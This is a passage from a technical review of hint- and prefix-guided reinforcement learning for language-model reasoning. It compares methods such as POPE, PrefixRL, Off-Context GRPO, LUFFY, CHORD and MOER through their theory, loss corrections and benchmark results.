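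Xia and colleagues justify this penalty with an exact relation. Averaged over correct traces written with the hint, $\rho$ equals $\log(p_h/p)$ plus a KL divergence, where $p_h$ and $p$ are the success rates with and without the hint, so $p \geq p_h e^{-\rho}$. This bound weakens quickly as traces get longer. A reliance of 0.02 per token adds up to 10 over 500 tokens, and if half the hinted attempts succeed, the lower bound on $p$ is only 0.00002. The relation also describes the model before the update, so we can't use it to predict how much the model will learn.

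The experiments give better support for the penalty. With it, the hint writer produced shorter hints with fewer formulas, and average mathematics accuracy rose by 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. In one problem, the task is to find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. The hint written with the penalty is to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. The hint written without the penalty sets up the coordinates and equations in 108 words, and it raises the success rate to 38%, compared with 13% for the shorter hint.

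But the penalty does not always produce a conceptual hint. In another published example, the problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, and the hint mentions "a result just above 25" when the answer is exactly 25. HiLL is supposed to reject hints that reveal the answer, but it did not reject this one, and a model could learn to aim for the number instead of working it out.

HiLL's extra rollouts also make each training step take 2.6 times as long as GRPO's for Qwen and 3.8 times as long for Llama. The comparison gave every method 500 steps, so plain GRPO had much less computing time. *Reuse your FLOPs* made a stricter comparison at equal computation and found a large gain from prefixes. It is still unknown whether learned hints would keep their smaller lead at equal computation.

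## Why does a skill learned with a hint carry over to problems without one?

Models trained to continue partial solutions also get better at solving the same problems without them. The partial solution sits in the prompt, so training does not directly raise the probability of writing it, and a model that has only practised finishing proofs might still be unable to begin one. Qu and colleagues explain the transfer as *stitching*, in which the model learns to finish from a good position and then only has to reach a similar one on its own. Experiments in *Reuse your FLOPs* point to a further effect, *back-generalisation*, in which training with partial solutions changes how the model begins its answers when it isn't given one.

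### Learning the ending before the beginning

A toy problem shows how much work stitching can save. Suppose a solution consists of 20 choices between two options, and only one sequence of choices earns any reward. A model that guesses at random will find it about once in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 attempts.

If the model is given the first ten choices as a prefix, it needs about $2^{10}$ = 1,024 attempts to find the other ten. If it learns those from a single success, it has to guess only the first ten when the prefix is taken away, because it can already finish from there. That takes about another 1,024 attempts, for a total of about 2,048, or about 500 times fewer than without the prefix.

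Qu and colleagues describe the process in more general terms. The model can earn a reward by ordinary sampling from some states, but it rarely reaches those states by itself. The hint takes it there, and training teaches it how to continue. Successful attempts also show which states are worth reaching. This is hard to know in advance because a half-finished argument can look promising and lead nowhere. When an attempt without a hint happens to reach one of these states, it has a good chance of succeeding, and the reward then also reinforces the steps that led there. This last stage can happen in POPE because half of its training prompts contain no hint.

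In the toy problem, the unguided model still has to reproduce the first ten choices exactly. With real text, exact reproduction would be practically impossible. A model that gives each token of a 200-token hint a probability of 0.5 will write that hint about once in $10^{60}$ attempts. Stitching can therefore work for language models only if many different texts can lead to the same position.

### How backtracking widens the overlap

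Qu and colleagues suggest that the relevant state is the model's internal representation of the text so far, rather than the exact tokens. Two openings may differ in wording but define the same variables and pursue the same idea. If their representations are similar, the model will predict similar continuations, and training it to continue one opening will also affect how it continues the other. Transfer should therefore increase as the states in guided and unguided attempts overlap more.

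Long reasoning should increase this overlap, because models that reason at length don't always continue directly from the end of a hint. They may restate the question, check earlier steps, or go back to the beginning and try another approach. What they write after going back can be close to what they would write without a hint. If the attempt succeeds, the model has in effect practised solving the problem from somewhere near the start. In the toy problem, this would be like starting after the tenth choice, returning to the third and still reaching the end. This is why Qu and colleagues expect one fixed prefix per problem to be enough, although under standard theory the model would need practice from many points along a solution.

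### An instruction not to restate the hint

If overlap matters, discouraging the model from revisiting the hint should reduce transfer. Qu and colleagues tested this by changing the instruction that accompanies the partial solution. They told the model to use the partial solution silently and begin with the next step, without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it.

Compared with POPE's usual instruction, this one led the model to solve more of the hard problems with a hint, but lowered its pass@32 without hints. The new instruction therefore made the model's new skill more dependent on the hint, rather than simply making training less effective.

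One published example shows the difference in the reasoning. The problem asks for the smallest number that the following sum can never exceed, where the $b_i$ are positive numbers arranged in a circle and $n \geq 4k$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=0}^{k} b_{i+j}^2}}.$$

The hint is to make each number a tiny fraction of the one before it, so that $n-k$ of the terms approach 1 and the rest approach 0. After training with the usual instruction, and without the hint, the model still considered making the later numbers small compared with $b_i$, and it noticed that the circle limits how often this can work. After training with the new instruction, it set all the numbers equal and then tried general-purpose inequalities without making progress. Neither model wrote down the sequence from the hint. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the first model having learned the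 approach rather than the exact text.

*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* offers another explanation for the result, which it calls a "gluing mechanism". The model often restates the hint in its own answer. Those restated words are part of the rollout, so if the rollout succeeds, training makes them more likely. Later, when the model sees the problem without a hint, it starts by restating the question as usual and may then fill in the missing hint from memory.

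On this view, the model learns to write the hint, or at least a paraphrase of it. Telling it not to restate the hint would both prevent this learning and reduce overlap, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would let the model restate the hint but exclude the restated passages from the loss. If overlap is enough for transfer, the skill should still carry over. Neither version of the POPE paper includes this test.

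### Training only with prefixes

POPE also trains on unguided problems, so its results do not show whether training with hints alone would be enough. *Reuse your FLOPs* tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B only on problems with prefixes, keeping the prefix lengths within a fixed range, and then evaluating it with prefixes of every length, including none.

When training included fairly short prefixes, accuracy improved first at prefix lengths close to those in training, then at shorter lengths, and eventually on problems with no prefix. When training used only very long prefixes, accuracy on problems with no prefix took much longer to improve, but the improvement was measurable after 800 training steps.

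The source of the prefixes also mattered. When Qwen3-4B wrote them, practice with moderately long prefixes still helped Llama on unprefixed problems, but practice with only very long ones helped little, even after 800 steps. Another model's text may take Llama to positions it would seldom reach by itself, and a very long prefix leaves it little room to get back to more familiar ones.

### Strategies that spread, and some that disappear

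For each of two hard problems, *Reuse your FLOPs* next trained a model on prefixes cut from one correct solution, and examined what the model had learned by using keywords to track how often its answers mentioned a particular strategy.

In one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a test for whether a list of numbers can describe how many connections each point in a network has. At first, nearly 90% of the model's answers to the prefixed problem mentioned the theorem, but this share fell steadily during training. The share mentioning a theorem by Dirichlet rose from under 2%, even though the prefixes steered the model towards Erdős–Gallai. The same changes appeared in the model's answers to the unprefixed problem, which it had never trained on.

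In the other problem, over 90% of the prefixes did not contain the keyword, yet the keyword's frequency rose and fell together in prefixed and unprefixed answers.

Reinforcement learning makes a rare strategy more common if that strategy succeeds more often than the others, and the prefix makes success frequent enough for the difference to show. This suggests that the model is doing more than memorising its hints, but it does not explain why the change also affects answers without a prefix. The evidence comes from only two problems, and finding a keyword in an answer shows that the answer mentions a theorem, but not that the proof depends on it.

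### Learning from a different problem in the prompt

A prefix and its problem are always closely related. To see how much this matters, *Reuse your FLOPs* replaced the prefix with a different problem and its complete solution. The experiment used three problems that the base model almost never solved:

- **League:** A league has 16 teams in one division and 14 in the other. Each team has played every other team in its division once. What is the smallest $k$ for which games between the divisions can bring every team to exactly $k$ games?
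- **Friends:** In a group of 300, each person has fewer than $k$ friends. How small can $k$ be if there may be no way of adding friendships that gives everyone exactly $k$?
- **Sphere:** A sphere casts a parabolic shadow on a plane. How high is the point of projection?

The first two can be treated as questions about networks in which every point must have the same number of connections. The third is a geometry problem and has little in common with them.

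A model trained on the league problem with the solved friends problem in its prompt reached a pass@4 of 63% on the league problem (about 22% per attempt) and 60% on the friends problem (about 20% per attempt). Plain reinforcement learning on the league problem alone reached only 18% on that problem (about 5% per attempt) and led to little improvement on the friends problem. Training with the two problems swapped also improved performance on both, but training with unrelated pairs gave about the same results as training on one problem alone.

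The 60% result is more surprising than the 63%. A solved problem of the same kind is a useful hint, which helps explain the 63%, but the model never had to solve the friends problem during training. However, the prompt contained that problem's full solution throughout training, so the model might have learned to repeat it.

To check this, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the solution from the prompt when it saw only the friends problem. That probability barely changed during training. The trained model came to prefer a different correct solution, so it had not learned to copy the original word for word. It could still have learned the key idea or the final answer, 151, if it mentioned them while working on the league problem. Testing it on a new network problem with a different answer would help rule this out.

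### What the theory guarantees

*Reuse your FLOPs* also proves that prefixes can reduce the amount of practice a model needs. The proof concerns an idealised version of PrefixRL that estimates the chance of success from each partial solution and updates the model accordingly. Let $J$ be the success rate on the original problems, $J^*$ the best achievable rate and $\bar\pi_T$ the average of the policies over $T$ updates. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

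$$J^* - J(\bar\pi_T) \leq O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}}\right).$$

Here $p_0$ is the base model, $\mu$ is a policy that always writes the stored correct solutions, $N$ is the number of attempts per update, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate functions for estimating the chance of success. The $O$ omits a constant factor. The second term is the error in those estimates, and it shrinks as the model makes more attempts.

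The first term grows only logarithmically as the stored solutions become less probable under the base model. If the base model needed 1,000 attempts to find a solution, the KL divergence is about $\ln 1{,}000 = 6.9$. If it needed a million, the divergence is about 13.8. A problem that is 1,000 times harder to solve by luck therefore needs only about twice as many updates to make the first term equally small.

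The proof that plain reinforcement learning can do much worse uses a chain of choices like the one above. With $H$ choices and no prefix, each attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$, and a failure rules out only one of the $2^H$ possible sequences. With 20 choices, 10,000 attempts have less than a 1% chance of including a success.

With prefixes of every length, the model can learn the chain backwards. If it sees the first 19 choices, it needs two attempts on average to find the last one. Once it has learned that choice, it can start from the first 18 and again needs about two attempts to find the 19th. If it learns each choice from one success, the whole chain takes about 40 attempts instead of a million.

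The comparison is only with plain reinforcement learning. The stored solution contains all 20 choices, so a model could also solve this chain by copying that solution with SFT. The result does not show that using a solution as a prefix is better than imitating it.

The published bound also appears too optimistic for long solutions. Suppose a solution is a chain of 1,000 choices, the base model guesses each one at random, and the estimates of the chance of success are perfect. The proof averages the KL divergence over the choices, which gives $\ln 2$, and with the proof's explicit constant the bound after ten updates is $\sqrt{2\ln 2/10} = 0.37$. If this bound held, the model would solve the chain at least 63% of the time. But with the step size used in the proof, ten updates cannot raise the probability of any correct choice above 0.98, so the chance of getting all 1,000 right is below one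 in ten billion. The error seems to come from averaging the divergence over the choices instead of summing it. Correcting this makes the bound grow with the length of the solution, but far more slowly than $2^H$, so prefixes keep their large advantage over plain reinforcement learning in this example.

Real training departs from the theory in other ways. The idealised algorithm draws new prefixes of all lengths at every update, and half the time it also tries the stored solution's next token. PrefixRL uses three fixed prefixes per problem, and POPE uses one. Qu and colleagues add that a model may be unable to reproduce human solutions exactly, which the theory requires, and that learning one problem can interfere with learning another.

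### Where the two accounts disagree

The simplest form of stitching could work for a learner that stores a separate rule for every possible text. Practice with hints would improve only how that learner finishes its answers, and the way it starts them would stay the same until an unguided attempt earned a reward. *Reuse your FLOPs* rejects this as a full explanation because training only on prefixed problems changed how the model began its answers to unprefixed ones. Learning how to continue one text must therefore have changed how the model continued others.

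Qu and colleagues' account allows for this, since it relies on similar texts having similar internal representations. The remaining disagreement is about how closely unguided answers should follow the hint. Qu and colleagues treat resemblance to the hint as a sign of successful transfer, but in the Erdős–Gallai example the skill transferred while the model was abandoning the strategy in its prefixes. Both findings make sense if transfer depends on the overlap between the model's own guided and unguided answers. The hint then helps the model find answers that work, but the model does not have to keep the hint's approach.

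The papers also report different results with long prefixes. In the earlier version of the POPE paper, giving the model the first quarter of every solution reduced the number of unsolved problems no faster than plain reinforcement learning. PrefixRL used 40% to 80% of each solution and made large gains. The kind of solution may explain the difference. The first quarter of a concise written proof can contain the main idea, whereas a prefix covering nearly half of a model's long reasoning may consist of false starts. Nobody has compared the two kinds of solution at the same level of difficulty.

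Neither group measured whether guided and unguided attempts produce similar internal representations, so neither account has direct evidence for its central claim. *Reuse your FLOPs* describes its version of the idea as speculation. Without that measurement, it is hard to predict before training which hints will help.

It is also unclear how far a skill learned with hints carries over to other problems. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 programming problems using GRPO, with or without hints. The hints were either pseudocode or a statement of the key idea. With hints, the model reached about 60% accuracy on the training problems after 60 to 70 steps, compared with 170 without them.

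Zhang and colleagues then compared the models at this equal level of accuracy. The models trained with hints did about as well as the others when the test problems were the training problems in another programming language, or with a new story around the same task. They did worse on different problems that called for the same type of algorithm, and on unrelated problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hints tie the learning more closely to the particular training problems.

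Training length is another possible explanation. The model without hints had trained for at least 100 more steps, which may have improved its programming in general. Comparing the models after the same number of steps would help separate the effect of the hints from the effect of training length.

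## Does steering the samples leave the objective unchanged, and should the loss be corrected?

Steering doesn't change the loss formula, but it can change which model does best under it. In SFT this is intended, since new training text gives the model a new target. In guided reinforcement learning it is a side effect, because training rewards answers written with a hint that the model won't have when people use it. Developers can correct the loss for this mismatch, but with the exact correction, the gradient vanishes on problems the model never solves alone, which are the ones hints were meant to help with. Other methods change the loss to use expert traces directly. Papers on several of these methods reported gains over SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but software bugs had weakened some of the SFT runs in those comparisons.

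### One formula, different optima

If the training traces come from a distribution $\pi$, the SFT loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ plus a term that does not depend on the model $p$. The loss is lowest when $p = \pi$, so changing the distribution of training traces changes the optimal model. In the earlier toy case with three correct traces, training on the expert's trace and training on projected traces both minimise a cross-entropy, and both optimal models are always right. However, the first model writes the expert's trace every time, while the second writes the three traces 80%, 15% and 5% of the time.

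The same reasoning applies to mistakes in the data. About 6% of the projected chemistry traces for Qwen ended in a wrong answer, and a model that fitted the training set perfectly would reproduce those wrong answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model pursues a reward instead of a fixed text. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$, $r$ the reward and $h$ a hint or partial solution. Training can then aim at either of two averages:

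$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_q\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[r(q,y)\right], \qquad J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_q\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,h)}\left[r(q,y)\right].$$

Users benefit only from $J$, the unguided objective. A run that samples every rollout with a hint and applies the ordinary GRPO update instead optimizes $J_h$, the guided objective. POPE and PrefixRL use both guided and unguided prompts, so they optimize $J + wJ_h$, where $w$ is the number of guided prompts per unguided prompt (1 in POPE and 3 in PrefixRL).

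### When the objectives share a best policy

*Reuse your FLOPs* proves that this mixture is consistent, meaning that any policy that maximises $J + wJ_h$ also maximises $J$. The theorem assumes that every stored trace is correct and that the model could in principle learn a policy $\mu$ that writes the stored trace for each problem with probability 1.

Without a prefix, $\mu$ solves every problem by writing the stored trace. Given the opening of that trace, it writes the rest, so it also solves every prefixed problem. It therefore earns full reward on both terms. Any policy with the same total reward must also earn full reward on both, because neither term can go higher.

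Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, give a counterexample in which guided training picks the worst possible policy. The model uses a shortcut with probability $\theta$ and a robust method otherwise. The shortcut always works with the hint and never works without it, as copying a number out of the hint might. The robust method works with probability $\beta$ in either case. The two objectives are therefore

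$$J(\theta) = (1-\theta)\beta, \qquad J_h(\theta) = \theta + (1-\theta)\beta.$$

The unguided objective is highest at $\theta = 0$ and the guided one at $\theta = 1$. Adding unguided prompts to the training set does not always help, as the case $\beta = 0.3$ shows.

| Policy | $J$ | $J_h$ | $J + J_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shortcut | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the robust method | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

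In general, the mixture favours the shortcut whenever $\beta < w/(1+w)$. That threshold is one half with POPE's mixture and three quarters with PrefixRL's.

The theorem and the counterexample are both correct because the example violates the theorem's second assumption. No policy in the example can reliably solve the problem without the hint, so $\mu$ does not exist. If $\beta$ were 1, the robust method would earn full reward on both terms, and optimizing the mixture would select it. The example also assumes that the model uses the shortcut equally often with and without the hint. A model that could treat the two prompts differently would use the shortcut only when given the hint, so its unguided answers would not suffer.

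A language model can tell the prompts apart, but it answers both with the same parameters, so real training lies between these cases. Training also stops far from the theorem's perfect policy. After training with POPE, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved its hard problems in only 15.5% of unguided attempts. The theorem does not describe the path to the optimum, and *Reuse your FLOPs* notes that the gradients along the way differ from those of standard reinforcement learning.

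The guided and unguided objectives can also diverge in practice. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to restate the partial solution, its success with hints rose but its pass@32 without them fell. Guided training therefore depends on back-generalisation to transfer the skill to unguided prompts, which the consistency theorem does not guarantee.

### Reweighting guided rollouts

Agrawal and colleagues propose to keep the hints and correct the loss. Their method, Off-Context GRPO, relies on importance sampling, which lets samples from one distribution stand in for samples from another if each one gets the right weight:

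$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,h)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q,h)}\, f(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[f(y)\right].$$

If the hint made a rollout ten times as likely, that rollout gets a weight of one tenth. The reweighting identity holds for any quantity $f$, provided the model with the hint can still produce every answer it could produce without the hint.

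GRPO already contains a ratio of this kind, namely each token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that wrote the rollout. When a hint shaped the rollout, the developer has to decide which of these two probabilities to condition on the hint.

| Hint in the numerator (updated model) | Hint in the denominator (older copy) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
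| Yes | Yes | Improves answers to prompts with hints, as in POPE, PrefixRL and BREAD |
| No | No | Treats guided rollouts as if the model had written them unaided |
| No | Yes | Corrects for the hint, as in Off-Context GRPO |

Masking the gradient on the prefix, as PrefixRL does, doesn't change this choice, because the tokens after the prefix still depend on it.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried leaving the hint out of both places. The gradients grew early in training, and the reward then collapsed. Failed rollouts may be the cause. In ordinary reinforcement learning, penalizing a wrong answer makes it rarer, so the model soon stops producing it and the penalty ends. With a hint, the model can keep producing the same wrong answer however improbable it has become without the hint, and the updates keep lowering that unhinted probability. SFT on guided answers also drops the hint without a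 correction, but it only raises the probability of fixed text, and that probability can't go above 1.

With the correction, successes and failures no longer count equally. Let $p$ be the model's success rate without the hint and $p_h$ its success rate with it. Averaged over the correct guided rollouts, the weight is the total unguided probability of all correct answers divided by their total guided probability, which is $p/p_h$. For failures the same calculation gives $(1-p)/(1-p_h)$. If the model succeeds 1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with the hint, the factors are

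$$\frac{0.01}{0.50} = 0.02 \quad\text{for successes}, \qquad \frac{0.99}{0.50} = 1.98 \quad\text{for failures}.$$

Before the correction, and without dividing by the standard deviation, a success has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure has −0.5. After the correction, successes average +0.01 and failures average −0.99. Individual weights vary around these averages. A solution that takes one idea from a light hint and works out the rest keeps much of its credit, while one that copies a full solution from the prompt keeps almost none.

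### Why the exact correction cannot rescue a hopeless problem

The correction is supposed to recover the unguided objective, and for whole answers it does so exactly. Let $s(y) = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)$, and let $S_+$ and $S_-$ be its averages over the correct and incorrect answers that the model writes without a hint. The expected corrected gradient is

$$p(1-p_h)\,S_+ \;-\; (1-p)\,p_h\,S_-.$$

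Since the probabilities of all answers always sum to one, the average of $s$ over all unguided answers is zero, so $(1-p)S_- = -p\,S_+$. Substituting this gives

$$p(1-p_h)\,S_+ + p\,p_h\,S_+ = p\,S_+ = \nabla p.$$

The average update does not depend on the guided success rate, so however good the hint is, it matches the update that unguided reinforcement learning would make and shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches zero. The first step of SFT on projected traces follows $\nabla \log p$, which is larger than this average update by a factor of $1/p$.

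Agrawal and colleagues point out that failures still produce an update when $p$ is close to zero, as long as the average $S_-$ is not zero. But $S_-$ equals $-pS_+/(1-p)$, so it shrinks with $p$. In the example above, successes and failures each contribute $0.005\,S_+$ to the gradient. At a success rate of one in a million, each would contribute $0.0000005\,S_+$.

If Off-Context GRPO learns more than plain GRPO, the reason must be the amount of noise in the estimate or the ways the algorithm used in practice differs from this calculation.

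Weighted guided rollouts could give less noisy estimates than unguided ones. Suppose every correct guided rollout had a weight of exactly 0.02. To estimate the unguided success rate from one rollout, we could record 1 for an unguided success, which happens 1% of the time, or 0.02 for a guided success, which happens half the time. Both methods average 0.01, but the standard deviation falls from about 0.1 to 0.01 with guidance. A gradient estimate could improve in a similar way, giving many small updates in the right direction, whereas plain GRPO depends on rare successes.

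Real weights vary much more. If each token of a 500-token answer is 0.98 times as likely without the hint, the weight of the whole answer is $0.98^{500}$, or about 0.00004. Another answer that depends less on the hint could have a weight thousands of times larger, and a handful of such answers would then dominate the update.

The working algorithm avoids this by applying the ratio token by token. In the same example, each token keeps 98% of its credit, whereas the exact correction would leave 0.004%. With this weaker correction, the update no longer follows the unguided gradient, which may be why the method can learn anything from problems with $p$ near zero.

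It also means the two main guarantees apply to different versions of the method. The proof that the correction recovers the unguided gradient uses the ratio for the whole answer, while the proof that the ratio stays bounded uses the ratio for one token. The second proof assumes that each of the hint's $n$ tokens changes the log probability of the next answer token by at most $\eta$, so the token's ratio stays between $e^{-n\eta}$ and $e^{n\eta}$. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that developers should use the shortest hint that works. The advice is sensible, but the bound is loose. For a 100-token hint and $\eta = 0.1$, it allows ratios up to about 22,000.

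Clipping changes the update again. In GRPO, it removes the gradient from a token in a correct answer when the token's ratio exceeds 1.2, and from a token in a wrong answer when the ratio is below 0.8. Agrawal and colleagues made one update per batch, so in plain GRPO every ratio would be 1 and clipping would do nothing. With the hint in the denominator, many ratios start outside these limits. In a wrong answer, the update then doesn't penalize tokens that the hint made much more likely, and in a correct answer, it doesn't reinforce tokens that the hint made much less likely.

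### Results at three model sizes

Agrawal and colleagues trained on 595 problems from levels 3 to 5 of MATH that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times each. For each problem, they gave the model the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the reference solution, and used the shortest portion that led to at least one success in eight tries. If that was the whole solution, they asked the model to rephrase it. The fixed version of Off-Context GRPO chooses this portion once, before training, and the adaptive version chooses it again at each step. They also built their own versions of POPE, PrefixRL and BREAD, and repeated the experiment with smaller models on problems those models could not solve.

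Each cell gives pass@1 averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, then unguided pass@1 on the hard training problems, in per cent.

| Training | 7B, three seeds | 3B, one seed | 1.5B, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 / 0.7 | 22.0 / 0.3 | 17.2 / 1.2 |
| GRPO | 27.8 / 1.0 | 23.5 / 1.0 | 17.6 / 1.8 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 / 4.0 | 23.4 / 4.5 | 16.4 / 2.0 |
| BREAD | 29.5 / 5.7 | 22.7 / 4.7 | 17.5 / 2.4 |
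| POPE | 30.3 / 6.8 | 24.0 / 6.1 | 17.9 / 2.9 |
| Off-Context GRPO, fixed | 31.7 / 6.2 | 25.2 / 1.3 | 19.4 / 2.5 |
| Off-Context GRPO, adaptive | 30.8 / 2.5 | 24.4 / 1.7 | 18.9 / 0.5 |

The corrected method had the best benchmark average at every model size. POPE is the most informative comparison, because it used the same guided and unguided prompts and differed mainly in the ratio. The corrected method beat it by 1.4, 1.2 and 1.5 points at the three sizes. At the two smaller sizes, PrefixRL and BREAD scored below plain GRPO, by up to 1.2 points. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that small models are worse at carrying a skill from guided to unguided prompts, so they need the correction more. But POPE scored above GRPO at every size. Each method was also run with only one seed, so differences of about a point could be chance.

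Much of the lead comes from one benchmark, Gaokao2023, which uses questions from China's university entrance examination. At 7B, the fixed version beat GRPO by 7.6 points there, compared with 1.6 on AIME and 2.3 on OmniMath. Gaokao2023 scores are unstable. GRPO's had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across seeds, and the untrained model's score is 44.2% in one table and 42.0% in another. The advantage also disappears when the models get more attempts. At 3B and 1.5B, the fixed version's average pass@16 was slightly below GRPO's.

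The scores on the training problems fit the algebra better than the benchmark averages do. At 3B, the fixed version solved the hard problems in 1.3% of attempts, barely more than GRPO's 1.0% and far below POPE's 6.1%. We would expect this from an update that resembles the unguided gradient. Learning to solve the hard problems therefore explains little of the 3B model's benchmark gains. The heavier penalties on failures may have made the model more reliable in general, but no experiment tests this.

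GRPO was a weak baseline by design, since it was trained on problems chosen because they give it almost nothing to learn from. The result also depends on the kind of guidance. In a separate test with written hints instead of partial solutions, the fixed version averaged 28.0% over five benchmarks, GRPO 28.3%, and the adaptive version 29.7%.

*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to train an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can run code to examine them. When all eight of the model's attempts at a problem fail, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves it and turns the solution into a hint that leaves out the answer. The smaller model then makes eight more attempts with the hint. Adding these guided attempts raised the average over 13 benchmarks from 57.1% to 57.6% with ordinary rewards, and from 57.8% to 59.0% with a reward that discourages unnecessary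 use of code. The main ablation has no run with hints but without the correction, so it shows only their combined effect.

### Letting the loss absorb expert text

Developers can also train on the expert's own words and change the loss so that those words do less damage. Most of these methods give each expert token a weight that depends on $p$, the probability the model assigns to that token. The table shows how much influence a token has compared with its influence under ordinary SFT, before each method applies any overall weight to expert text.

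| Method | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| LUFFY | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| CHORD | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| MOER | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four alternatives sharply reduce the influence of very improbable tokens. They differ mostly in how they treat tokens that the model already expects.

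**Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT)**, which Zhao and colleagues combined with rewritten solutions, has the simplest weight, $p$ itself. Since $p\,\nabla\log p = \nabla p$, DFT maximises the sum of the token probabilities rather than the sum of their logarithms, as SFT does. It therefore has the same weakness as the policy gradient, but at the level of single tokens, because tokens with very low probability under the model contribute little to the gradient.

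Xie and colleagues describe this by calculating the probability that each loss pushes a token towards, given its current probability $p$. For SFT the target is always 1. For DFT it is $2p - p^2$, which is 0.75 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.002 when $p$ is 0.001. In their experiments, DFT's loss helped or hurt depending on the data. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised average mathematics accuracy from SFT's 23.9% to 37.3% on one training set and lowered it from 40.6% to 32.2% on another. With Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, it lowered accuracy from 47.4% to 38.6%, perhaps because the demonstrations contained knowledge that the model lacked.

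They therefore proposed a loss that follows a teacher model's probabilities where the expert's token looks improbable. This loss had the best average in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tested, but it requires a second model as the teacher.

**LUFFY** applies importance weights to the expert trace that it adds to each GRPO group. The probability that the expert gave each token is usually unknown, so LUFFY sets it to 1, and the weight becomes $p$, the model's own probability for the token. This is the same weighting that DFT uses, and it would make the model's output less and less varied. LUFFY therefore replaces $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$, which gives a token with probability 0.001 about ten times as much influence. It also removes GRPO's clipping from the model's own rollouts so that the model can move towards the expert more freely.

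Training is fragile without clipping. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *MOER* that LUFFY became unstable late in training with its usual settings, and collapsed midway when they made four updates per batch of rollouts. Their reproduction of LUFFY with Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for plain GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LUFFY had the best MMLU-Pro score of the three methods but scored only 2.7% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. That is far below chance, which suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in a form the grader could read.

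**UFT** (Liu et al.) has the model continue from the opening of an expert solution and shortens that opening as training proceeds. Unlike POPE and PrefixRL, it also trains the model to write the opening, using an ordinary SFT term, and trains the rest with the reward. Training therefore shifts gradually from imitation to reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH problems, UFT beat GRPO by an average of only 1.3 points.

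**CHORD**, from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, adds the two losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

One version lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. SFT followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which $\mu$ drops from 1 to 0 all at once. The other version keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 and multiplies each expert token's loss by $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the model gives the token a probability $p$ near 0.5.

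Zhang and colleagues chose the weight by tracking the entropy of the model's output during training. When they mixed in expert data with no token weights, the entropy rose sharply because the expert text disrupted patterns the model had already learned. When they weighted tokens by $p$, the entropy collapsed because training kept reinforcing tokens that were already likely. Weighting by $p(1-p)$ avoided both the sharp rise and the collapse.

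They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, whose style is very different. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, compared with 659 for Qwen's. On AMC, the model scored 62.5% with the weighted version, 58.4% with their best SFT run followed by reinforcement learning, and 52.1% with GRPO alone. Answers from the weighted version averaged 2,444 tokens, compared with 6,081 for the version that only lowers $\mu$, so the token weights helped the model learn from the expert without copying the expert's length. The benefit may depend on the starting model, because when Zhong and colleagues applied CHORD to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 45.2% on the six mathematics benchmarks, about the same as plain GRPO.

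Zhong and colleagues propose MOER, which combines a guided rollout with a modified SFT loss. In a guided rollout, the model continues from a prefix of an expert's reasoning trace, and the prefix shrinks from the whole trace to a tenth of it during training. If the continuation leads to a wrong answer, MOER replaces the rollout with the complete expert trace, so every guided example is correct. It trains on both the prefix and the continuation with an SFT loss that limits the influence of tokens with probabilities below 0.1, and it uses clipped GRPO for the unguided rollouts.

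Like Agrawal and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues argue that a continuation is off-policy with respect to the original question, even though the model wrote it. They found that the model gave continuation tokens clearly lower probabilities than tokens in its unguided answers. But treating continuations as expert text made little difference: average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks was 49.1%, compared with 48.9% under the ordinary GRPO loss. Replacing wrong continuations mattered much more. Without it, training collapsed and average accuracy fell to 46.2%.

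### A stronger baseline

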